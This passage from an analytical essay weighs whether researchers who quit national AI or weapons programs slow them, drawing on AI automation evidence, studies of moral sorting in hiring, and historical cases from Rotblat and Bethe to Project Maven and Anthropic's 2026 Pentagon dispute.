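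The slowdown would be much larger if the ten were exceptional. If each did the work of three ordinary colleagues, their departure would cut labour by a quarter and slow discovery by about 13 percent. The importance of computing therefore reduces the effect of every departure, but losing an exceptional researcher still slows discovery more than losing an ordinary one.

It's also unclear whether labour and computing deserve equal weight, as Cotra assumed for simplicity. If computing is much scarcer than the model supposes, adding or losing researchers makes almost no difference to progress. The best evidence on this is not public. METR examined confidential data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential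 RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, and that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a large part of the work at frontier labs, which could reduce what a program loses when a person leaves. METR found that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

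The effect on each researcher must be much larger than a doubling. By the square-root rule, doubling or tripling the rate at which researchers find algorithms takes four to nine times as much labour. After some months at that rate, they have used up many of the easier ideas, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at around tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally estimate twelvefold.

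Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a lower bound from different data. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, but if the code was as good and as concise as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

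If AI increases a program's labour tenfold, the effect of one researcher leaving depends on how it does so. Cotra describes the increase as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. In that case, a program with 100 researchers still loses a hundredth of its labour when one leaves, but that hundredth is ten times as much work as before. Alternatively, the AI systems might do as much work as 900 researchers regardless of who is there, in which case one departure removes a thousandth of the labour.

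The table applies the square-root rule to a program in which 10 of 100 equally good researchers leave without replacement.

| Assumption | Slower discovery of algorithms |
|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 10% |
| Labour and computing matter equally, no AI help | 5% |
| The same, but AI makes each researcher ten times as fast | 5% |
| The same, but AI does the work of 900 researchers without them | 0.5% |
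| Only computing matters | 0% |

Automation therefore makes a researcher's departure matter little only if the remaining researchers can direct the AI agents that person was using. If they already have as many agents as they can usefully supervise, the program loses about as large a share of its progress as it would have before automation.

### Which parts of the job AI can take over

AI has become good at running a research project once somebody has chosen the question. In TasteVal, the model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts eight unpublished problems, such as choosing training data or predicting human preferences, and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jaffe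 and Sherburn kept the best human attempt on each problem for comparison.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of these best attempts with 2.3 times less computing (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The models' computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled about every 15 months.

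For replaceability, a model's cost matters as much as its score. If a program loses someone good at designing experiments, it can start running many copies of a model that is at least as good at it that same afternoon. However, the experts had no AI assistance, and a researcher who leaves a lab today would have been working with it. The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, while much of a senior researcher's work is hard to check and slow to give feedback.

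Other results suggest that models are weaker there. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes skilled people. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful.

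Choosing between projects is still difficult for them too. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which people tended to agree. Another human researcher would pick the preferred proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 managed 60 percent, and guessing would give 50. (Benton is the same researcher who left Anthropic that month.)

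*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with the papers that people later published in the same areas. The agents were fairly good at identifying a field's broad directions but much worse at turning them into the specific approaches that researchers chose. Agreement with a research community is an imperfect test, because a good idea may be one that nobody else has had, but the result agrees with the other two.

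For now, a program should find it easiest to do without people who mainly write code and run experiments that others have specified. Losing someone who decides what is worth doing could harm a program more in 2026 than it would have in 2023, because each of that person's decisions now leads to much more work.

### How long human departures will matter

Specialised researchers may not stay hard to replace. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI will probably reach the level they call Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world. Human researchers could still add something at that point, because the definition doesn't compare AI alone with AI plus human help. But the program could lose any one of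 them, and perhaps all of them, without stopping.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies to find the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from METR's measurements predicts tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Real research is messier than a test, and if AI is that much less reliable at it, a lab will need people for longer.

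Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt predictions of a particular year, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend, given how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models. A researcher leaving mainly to deprive a program of their work should expect that effect to shrink, and it could be mostly gone if they wait two years for a better moment.

All of this evidence about automation comes from private labs, and a state program may be behind them. If the best models reach classified networks late, or the program has less computing power to run them, its human researchers will stay important for longer than Anthropic's. Once the models arrive, the citizenship and clearance rules that now make a cleared specialist hard to replace could matter less. The government has to approve an AI system for classified work, but it can then run more copies without checking citizenship or waiting 243 days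 for a clearance.

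## Would the successor be less scrupulous, and would it matter?

A person who leaves the program may be replaced by someone just as able who objects to different things, and the program's results may differ as a result. The argument that leaving is pointless assumes, as its second premise, that this difference will be for the worse. There is a good economic reason to expect that, but the difference may be small, and in many jobs it would rarely affect the work.

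### How objections sort people

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, describe the mechanism with a simple model. A worker accepts a job if

*w* − *c* − *θ* × *I* ≥ *u*

where *w* is the pay, *c* the cost of the effort, *I* how immoral people think the job is, *θ* how much this worker minds doing such work, and *u* what the worker would get from the best alternative. Everyone whose *θ* is below (*w* − *c* − *u*)/*I* takes the job. So the worse a job looks, the more it has to pay, and the people who take it are those who mind least.

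In the model, the successor can be more scrupulous than the colleagues who stayed, though less scrupulous than the person who left. Suppose 100 equally able researchers differ only in how much they object to a program, and it employs the 40 who object least. One of the 40 learns something alarming and quits. To replace her, the program has to raise its pay slightly, which attracts the next person in the ranking. That person objects less than she now does, but more than any of the 39 who stayed.

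The outcome is worse if the program already paid enough to attract 80 people for its 40 places. Then the successor could be any of the 40 still waiting, and a manager may well prefer one with no objections. A rich lab with a long queue of applicants is probably closer to this case.

### Evidence from pay

The economist Robert Frank looked for this pattern in 1996 among recent Cornell graduates. *The price of morals* (Benedict, McClough and McClough, 2006) reports that Frank found a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in the graduates' pay than their gender or human capital, such as education and experience.

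Benedict and colleagues doubted that new graduates had had time to weigh money against morals, so they studied 440 business economists. Those at profit-making firms earned an average of $105,475, and those in universities, government and other non-profit work earned $76,515, a gap of 38 percent. After a statistical correction for who chooses which sector, the gap grew to almost 150 percent. The larger estimate deserves some suspicion because it depends so heavily on the correction. The moral ratings are also odd, because the students who supplied them put government in the middle group with banks and insurers, and transport and manufacturing at the bottom. The students may have been rating something other than how harmful the work was.

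Swiss data give a more modest estimate. Schneider and colleagues asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral 20 industries were, then compared the ratings with 32,638 wage records. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8 percent more an hour, after controlling for workers' age, experience and other factors. With a different set of industries and raters who broadly represented the Swiss population, the premium was 9.1 percent. Tobacco and weapons firms might still pay well for reasons unrelated to morality, so the researchers also ran experiments.

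### A job that someone will always do

In the first experiment, 240 people in Zurich played a game in which they could lie about the roll of a die to earn more at a charity's expense. Schneider and colleagues classed the 66 who lied only to their own advantage as having low moral concern. Then everyone competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. The job in some groups was to give a client honest advice, and in others it was to recommend the only one of ten options that gave the client nothing and cost UNICEF the price of a child's malaria treatment, and to call it the best choice.

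Almost everyone wanted the honest job. Low-concern participants asked for the dishonest job 91 percent of the time, and the others did so 62 percent of the time. The dishonest job paid on average 2.58 francs a round more than the honest one, which settled at around 2.90. Participants also did less of the dishonest work, completing fewer than four units a round compared with about six for the honest job.

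The low-concern participants got the dishonest work in about 76 percent of rounds and the others in about 50 percent. At those rates, and if both kinds of job drew on the same mix of people, the low-concern group made up roughly 37 percent of the people doing the dishonest work, compared with 27.5 percent of all participants. They were overrepresented, but most of the people who did the dishonest work still came from the more scrupulous group.

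The second experiment is closer to the situation of a researcher who has heard that quitting is pointless. Its 354 participants could refuse a job, but a computer would then do it, so refusing prevented nothing. The job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Anyone who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to reduce the transfer from 0.60 francs to 0.40. The computer always moved the full 0.60, so a person who cared only about results had a reason to take the job.

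Even so, the more scrupulous participants asked for the work 79 percent of the time and the others 97 percent. In the last five rounds, the work paid about 1.6 times as much as a matching job that moved money to the gun-safety charity. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mainly wanted to avoid doing the harmful work themselves. If researchers behave the same way, a program will tend to lose its most scrupulous staff even when the argument that they should stay is sound.

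The matching job produced no such sorting, as people with stronger moral concerns were no more likely than others to do it. This matters for a national AI program because many potential recruits will regard the work as a service to their country. Columbia Business School describes field experiments by Vanessa Burbano in which workers gave up some pay for an employer they considered socially responsible. A successor who joins out of patriotism may be as scrupulous as the person who left but disagree about the danger. Someone who leaves because of the danger will care more about that disagreement than about the successor's general honesty.

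### How much the job leaves to judgement

A successor's scruples affect results only where the job involves choices. The gun experiment gives a rough idea of how much. Less scrupulous workers chose to pay for the better outcome in 16 percent of cases, and more scrupulous workers did so in 40 percent. These figures combine the harmful job with the beneficial one, where paying increased the good done. In the harmful job, paying cut the net harm from 1.20 francs to 0.80. At those rates, a less scrupulous worker would do about 1.14 francs of harm on average and a more scrupulous one 1.04, a difference of 9 percent.

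By the break-even rule for the invented researcher, leaving would then lower the expected harm unless the chance of a replacement were above 92 percent. The result depends heavily on how much of the harm the worker can prevent. The table varies only that amount and keeps the rates at 16 and 40 percent.

| Share of the harm the worker can prevent | Extra harm from a less scrupulous successor | Leaving lowers expected harm if the chance of a replacement is below |
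|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| One third, as in the experiment | 9% | 92% |
| All | 40% | 71% |

A researcher who tunes training runs is near the top of the table. Her manager wants the model to score better and can see whether it does. She can work slowly or mention strange behaviour she notices, but most of her work involves no moral choices, and a successor of equal skill would produce much the same model.

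Someone who writes safety reports has more discretion, because he chooses which tests to run, how hard to look for bad results and how plainly to describe them. Readers can't easily tell what he left out, so a less scrupulous successor could produce a more reassuring report without writing anything false. Whether this changes anything depends on the reader. If the program would deploy the system regardless of the report, the writer's honesty affects only the record, at least until someone outside the program reads it.

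The choice of official may matter most in a post with the power to block a release, since one decision could prevent a disaster. But the leadership fills that post and may avoid anyone likely to use the power. It can also overrule whoever it appoints, so in a state program the post may have almost no power in practice. Suppose a scrupulous official would block a dangerous release 60 percent of the time and the successor 20 percent. If superiors overturn half of all blocks, the difference in their chances of stopping the release falls from 40 percentage points to 20.

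The table assumes that the job does harm on balance, which may not be true of the report writer or the official. If their work does more good than harm, leaving makes things worse at the program even if nobody replaces them.

In the gun experiment, workers in the harmful job paid to do the better thing about 34 percent of the time, twice as often as workers in the beneficial job. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Higher pay seems to explain part of the difference, and some workers may have wanted to make amends. Either way, the result should make people less confident about how a successor will behave. People who accept a doubtful job can still behave decently in it, so the successor may not resemble the zealot who would take the chemical weapons job if George refused.

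### One percent slower, ten percent less aware

Participants in a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, quantified the choice. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had proposed that safety staff at the labs pledge to refuse capabilities work, check that every project was good on balance even if their employer called it safety, and resist the promotions and respect that came with doing otherwise. Gao thought some safety work at labs was worth doing but the average project was probably harmful.

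One commenter replied that safety staff advance capabilities anyway and would do better to quit. Another objected that when one worker quits, the replacement is slightly less competent and much less aware of the risk, and little else changes. This commenter said that if only some of the worried researchers left, AI would slow by 1 percent and the field would lose 10 percent of its awareness of risk. Labs with less awareness would disclose less and be less likely to support regulation or a pause.

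The first commenter thought this was the wrong comparison, because someone who leaves can spend the same effort opposing the lab from outside. They argued that whether this works better than staying depends on how hard the organisation has become to reform. They cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised it publicly, and thought he did more good by quitting than he could have done by staying.

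The 1 percent slowdown and the 10 percent share of the field's awareness are one commenter's guesses, with no data behind them, but they are compatible. By the rough model in which losing a tenth of the researchers slows a program by 3 percent, a 1 percent slowdown means losing three or four percent of them without replacement. To hold 10 percent of the field's awareness, those people would have to be about three times as concerned as the average researcher, which is easy to believe of people who resign over risk.

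Over five years, a 1 percent slowdown is about 18 days. Quitting is then worthwhile if those 18 days are worth more than the awareness lost. If departures slow AI by *s* percent and remove *a* percent of the labs' awareness, the leavers' outside work may do as much good as *o* percent of that awareness would inside. The break-even value of a 1 percent slowdown is then (*a* − *o*)/*s* percent of awareness.

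| Slowdown | Awareness lost inside | Equivalent gained outside | Quitting is better if a 1% slowdown is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0% | 10% of awareness |
| 3% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% of awareness |
| 1% | 2% | 0% | 2% of awareness |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 5% of awareness |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | nothing |
| 0.2% | 10% | 0% | 50% of awareness |

In the last row, people who have no concerns replace four fifths of the lost work at the labs. The slowdown nearly disappears but the loss of awareness doesn't, and quitting looks terrible. In the row above it, the leavers do as much good outside as they did inside, so any slowdown is an added benefit. The two commenters could accept the same 1 and 10 percent and still disagree, because the answer depends so much on the outside work, which the original guess left out. That work also varies enormously between people, and someone who leaves quietly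 for an unrelated job does none of it.

They disagreed about the slowdown as well. The commenter who favoured quitting pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots much more useful, which sped up the race. If safety staff often make discoveries like that, 1 percent is too low. The other commenter replied that nobody can learn to control these systems without working on them, so avoiding every contribution to capabilities means giving up on safety research too. That may be true, but it's a reason to value the research, and it doesn't make the slowdown smaller.

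### What happens to those who stay

Averages for a whole field don't show what happens inside a team. If the people with doubts are the ones who leave, those who remain agree with each other more, and anyone who still has doubts has fewer people to share them with. The remaining staff also interview the next recruits. After a few rounds of departures and hiring, a program's staff could come to hold quite similar views without anyone intending it.

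The economist Albert Hirschman studied a related problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Hirschman argued that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain the loudest, are often the first to leave. He first came to the idea through Nigeria's railway, which kept performing badly even though customers could switch to trucks. The customers most likely to complain had switched, and the railway could count on public money to cover the lost revenue, so its managers felt little pressure from either exit or voice.

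A national AI program has the same kind of protection, but it loses staff rather than freight, and specialists with clearances are harder to replace. Hirschman also thought that the possibility of exit could make voice more effective. Managers have more reason to listen to a researcher who might resign than to one who obviously never will, particularly if several colleagues might leave too. But that influence lasts only while the threat is believable and the researcher hasn't carried it out.

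### The value of a lone objector

Losing one dissenter out of many should matter less than losing the only one. Suppose each worried person on a team has a 30 percent chance of speaking up about a dangerous plan, independently of the others. The chance that somebody speaks up is 1 − 0.7^*n*, where *n* is the number of worried people. The table compares this with the chance that at least two people speak up, which is the relevant figure if managers take an objection seriously only when more than one person makes it.

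| Worried people on the team | Chance that at least one objects | Chance that at least two object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 4 | 76% | 35% |

If one objection is enough, the first safety-minded person adds 30 percentage points and the fourth adds only 10, which favors staying where such people are rarest. If two objections are needed, the first person adds nothing and the fourth adds 13 points, so a lone safety-minded person might as well leave unless a second is likely to arrive.

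Safety researchers argued over a similar case online in early 2025. They imagined a reckless developer in a hurry, with about ten worried people among a thousand researchers. The optimists thought the ten could get up to 3 percent of the company's computing power if they stuck to measures that bothered nobody, such as monitoring how the company used its own models, so they usually advised people to stay at companies with very few safety staff. One made an exception for Anthropic, because many others there would try to put reasonable precautions in place and one more person would add much less.

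A sceptic put the share of computing at about 0.3 percent, but thought even that was enough for useful research. The more serious objection was that almost every useful precaution makes someone's work harder. Anyone who wants to change a working system has to persuade busy colleagues to risk breaking it, and ten typical safety researchers might not have the political skill to do that. One of the optimists conceded that at least some of the ten would need more of this skill than is usual in the field. So the case for staying where there are few other safety researchers is fairly weak for a brilliant researcher who hates meetings, and strongest for someone who is good at getting things done in an unfriendly organisation.

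A lone objector may have even less room to act in a state program, which nobody in that debate was discussing. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Agrippa agrees that having people inside AI labs seems useful, but finds it hard to imagine what a safety-minded researcher could have done inside the Manhattan Project to lower the risk of nuclear war. The project's scientists had far more influence over how the bomb worked than over what governments did with it. An AI researcher might have a better chance, because some of the danger comes from how the system itself behaves, which is partly a technical matter.

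### What staying does to a person

All these comparisons assume that the person who stays keeps their scruples. James Thomson, who had worked on Vietnam policy in the State Department and the White House, described in 1968 how officials' scruples lost their effect. People repeatedly kept quiet on one issue to be effective on the next. Those who objected became the official dissenters, whose views everybody could predict and therefore discount. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them at a meeting with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Hirschman used Thomson's account to explain why officials who opposed the war so rarely resigned over it.

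At an AI lab the pressure may be less dramatic. A manager is unlikely to order a safety researcher to work on capabilities, but much research advances both, and a new employee can refuse only so many borderline projects. After a while they may stop asking whether a project is the best thing to do for safety and ask only whether it could conceivably help. Pay makes this change easier to overlook. One participant in the discussion of Gao's pledge suggested that staff commit to giving almost everything they earn above about $100,000 to randomly chosen ineffective charities. If the money went to a cause they believed in, they would still have a reason to keep their employer happy.

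A gradual change of this kind would undermine the argument for staying. Suppose a researcher starts by doing the better thing 40 percent of the time, like the more scrupulous workers in the gun experiment, and that share falls by a fifth each year. After about four years she is down to 16 percent, the same as the less scrupulous group, and the program would be no worse off with a successor from that group. The rate of decline is invented, and some people don't change at all. Gao reports keeping roughly to the terms of the pledge for five years at OpenAI.

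Gao later added to the pledge a promise to stay in touch with people outside the frontier labs whose opinions on safety one respects, and to let them criticise one's plans. That seems sensible, because people who are slowly changing their minds to suit an employer have trouble noticing it. The promise is much harder to keep in a classified program, where a researcher can discuss the work only with colleagues who chose to stay.

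## What happened when scientists and companies withdrew from national weapons and AI work?

A few scientists and companies have withdrawn from national weapons or AI programs. For each case, one can ask whether the work slowed down, who took it over, whether the successor behaved differently, and what the person or company that left did next.

### Joseph Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project as a member of the British team and arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he explains that he worked on a bomb only because he feared Germany would build one. In October 1944 James Chadwick, who headed the British team, told him that according to intelligence reports the Germans were not working on one, and Rotblat decided to leave.

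Rotblat already had doubts by then. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could prove that much of it was invented, because he had been somewhere else on the dates in the file. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

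The project tested its first bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left. His main job had been to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission. It is unclear who took this over, but any competent physicist would have made the same measurements, so the successor's scruples could hardly have mattered. Even if nobody took it over, the delay would have been tiny. If Rotblat had been doing a thirtieth of all the remaining work, which is a generous estimate, the others would have finished about a week late without him. That delay would be too short to detect in the history of such a large project.

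Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but they stayed. He writes that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral qualms. He might have changed a few minds, but he was forbidden to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

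After the war, Rotblat moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. He could probably have done much of this work even if he had stayed on the Manhattan Project, since former colleagues who joined him at Pugwash had stayed until the end.

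### Pyotr Kapitsa and the Soviet bomb

Kapitsa probably doesn't deserve his reputation in the West as the physicist who refused to build a bomb for Stalin. The historian David Holloway reviewed Kapitsa's published letters for The New York Review of Books in 1990 and found no sign that he opposed a Soviet bomb. Kapitsa objected to how Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the project, treated scientists, and he wanted to look for a cheaper and quicker method than the American one. Beria spread the story that Kapitsa didn't want to work on the bomb, in order to make him look unpatriotic.

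In November 1945, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin asking to leave the Soviet atomic bomb project. He also proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature, and that the project should choose its leaders for what they had already achieved. A common complaint about Igor Kurchatov, the less eminent physicist in charge of the science, was that he had not achieved enough. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suspects that Kapitsa was really asking for more power. If his request to leave was a bluff, it failed, because Stalin let him go in December.

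The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about 18 months later than the scientists had planned. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes the delay to problems with the reactor that made the plutonium, and nothing seems to connect it with Kapitsa. The program continued with the approach he had criticised, copying the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. If copying was the fastest way to build a bomb, his departure may have helped the program.

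The project didn't need to replace Kapitsa, because Kurchatov was already running the science. In August 1946 the government also dismissed Kapitsa from the institute he had founded in Moscow and made Anatoly Aleksandrov its director. *History of P.L. Kapitza Institute for Physical Problems* (Troyanovskiy, 2025) associates Aleksandrov's time there with the atomic project. Lev Landau, a theorist whom Kapitsa had got out of prison in 1939, did calculations for the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, according to *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008). The program may have gained more from the institute under its new director than it lost when Kapitsa left the committee.

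Kapitsa was lucky to survive. Beria wanted to arrest him, which Holloway thinks would almost certainly have led to his death, but Stalin refused. Kapitsa spent the next few years doing small experiments at his country house, some with a military purpose. One project was to use energy beams against aircraft and missiles, which is hard to reconcile with the legend. He got his institute back in 1955 and won a Nobel Prize in 1978.

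Kozhevnikov compares Kapitsa with Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who stayed in his post and tried to limit the damage. Vavilov's academy dismissed Kapitsa on the government's orders, and a year later Vavilov privately asked another institute to hire him. Kozhevnikov thinks that someone with firmer principles might have been more dangerous to Soviet science in the same position. This is one of the best historical cases for keeping a scrupulous person in such a post. But Vavilov also carried out harsh measures against geneticists. When he drafted a mild speech for a campaign against physicists in 1949, colleagues pressed him to make it more aggressive, and he gave in.

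### When most of Los Alamos left

Most of the senior scientists left Los Alamos at about the same time after the war, so the effect on the program may be easier to see than when one person leaves. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division, which designed the weapons. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay written in 1954, Bethe (1982) recalls that the division shrank from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Production of existing bombs also fell sharply. Few of the scientists seem to have left in protest. They wanted to teach and do open research again, and many agreed to return part-time after the Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy.

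Bethe admits that Los Alamos was very weak in 1946 but denies that this delayed the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs a highly efficient fission bomb to ignite it, and the calculations needed fast computers, which only became available in 1951 and 1952. More theorists would probably have spent the intervening years on a design that turned out not to work. If he is right, even a mass departure may do little to slow a program that is limited by something other than people, as AI may be by computing power. However, Bethe had a reason to play down any delay, because he was answering a book that gave the laboratory no credit for the hydrogen bomb.

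He also describes Edward Teller's departure. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1951. Teller left that September because he wanted an earlier test and thought some of his colleagues weren't up to the job. The design ran into major difficulties a few months later, but the remaining scientists solved them, and the test took place on schedule in November 1952.

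Meanwhile, Teller was campaigning for a second weapons laboratory. Bethe complains that senior people at Los Alamos wasted precious time answering him. The government opened the new laboratory in Livermore, California, in July 1952, and it became a major designer of nuclear weapons. Teller's actions after he left probably affected the American program more than the loss of his work did.

Earlier, in 1944, Teller declined to lead the detailed calculations for the implosion bomb, the type the United States later used at Nagasaki. Partly for this reason, the laboratory brought in several British scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, whom Bethe remembered as very hardworking. Fuchs was also a Soviet spy, and he passed on the design that the Soviet Union copied for its first test. He certainly behaved differently from Teller, but nobody could have predicted how by asking which man was more scrupulous.

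### What Bethe said about being replaceable

Bethe started working on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, although he had opposed the program. That April, he had argued in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950) that a war fought with such weapons would destroy the liberties it was meant to defend.

His explanation has become a well-known example of the argument from replaceability. Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* quotes it from a 1968 magazine profile as "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." The entry replaces his next words with an ellipsis, but Garwin and von Hippel's *In Memoriam* quotes them from a later biography. Bethe said that if he were around Los Alamos, he "might still be a force for disarmament". In both versions he added that this seemed logical, but that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

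The short version keeps Bethe's claim that someone would fill his place but omits his claim that he would do some good there that his replacement would not. The omitted claim is the second premise of the case for staying, so leaving it out changes the argument.

Bethe was also looking back over more than 15 years. In his 1954 essay he gave a different reason, that he had hoped to prove a hydrogen bomb impossible. A convincing proof would have applied to the Soviet Union too and made both countries safer. Teller and Ulam's design ended that hope in the spring of 1951. By then Bethe was already involved, and he took charge of the theoretical work on the new design. Garwin and Gottfried (2005), in *Hans in War and Peace*, explain that he and other former opponents assumed the Russians would make the same discovery. The "somebody else" who would build the bomb could therefore be another physicist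 in New Mexico or a rival country, and refusing to work on it might be pointless because of one but not the other.

A researcher might join an AI program hoping to show that a dangerous system can't work, and then find that it can. The original reason for joining then becomes a reason to leave, but by now the researcher has colleagues, responsibilities and a new argument for staying.

Bethe did become a force for disarmament, or at least for arms control. He led a government study of a nuclear test ban and advised the American delegation at talks in Geneva in 1958. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned all tests except those underground, though Garwin and Gottfried think it did little to slow the arms race. His public articles also helped turn Congress against missile defence.

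He believed that scientists who worked on weapons earned the right to be heard about how governments used those weapons. This view has some merit, but he had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, so presidents would probably have listened to him even if he had not worked on the hydrogen bomb.

Bethe's initial reluctance to work on the American hydrogen bomb probably made little difference to the program. He told a government hearing in 1954 that he didn't think the work had suffered any delay, because there had been no clear technical program to follow in early 1950 (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

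Briggle reports that in 1983 someone asked Bethe whether it was right to take part in an immoral project because others would do it anyway. Bethe said no, but only to save his own soul: "My refusal does not save the world." In 1995 he called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons and said that individuals could influence governments by withholding their skills. These views are compatible because one refusal may achieve almost nothing, but refusal by most of the people with the necessary skills could stop a program.

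### Google and Project Maven

A company's withdrawal should be easier to notice than one person's. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. After Google's employees learned of the work in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a petition against taking part in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

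The resignations alone could not have forced this decision, because Google could easily replace a dozen people. Its managers were presumably more worried about the thousands who had signed the petition and might leave next. Some engineers also refused to build a security feature the company needed for classified work. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles.

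Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company that already worked closely with the military, took on a central role, and Amazon, Microsoft and the defence start-up Anduril also contributed. There is no public sign that the change caused a long delay. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to almost $1.3 billion.

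The work also moved closer to combat. Google had described its own contribution as non-offensive, but by February 2024 American forces were using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. A less scrupulous successor could explain this change, but the technology had also improved enormously in six years, and the Pentagon might well have asked Google for the same thing.

Google also probably wouldn't have refused forever. In February 2025, less than seven years after promising not to work on weapons, it removed that promise from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. The promise kept Google out of some military work during that time, but the military still seems to have gotten what it wanted.

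### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over military AI began with government demands, not a staff petition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates, citing a later court opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and the company refused on February 26. A week later Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

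So Anthropic didn't exactly withdraw. It was willing to go on supplying the military under its existing limits, and the government threw it out.

The Pentagon had signed agreements with three other labs the previous summer, so it already had possible substitutes. Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, and xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms. But replacing software takes longer than signing a contract. The 180-day limit suggests officials thought a complete switch could take up to six months. It doesn't show how long the switch took or how much worse the military's work was in the meantime.

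OpenAI was a more accommodating supplier, though perhaps less so than the Pentagon first wanted. Its contract allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics objected that these protections depended heavily on existing law and the government's interpretation of it. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using its systems to spy on Americans.

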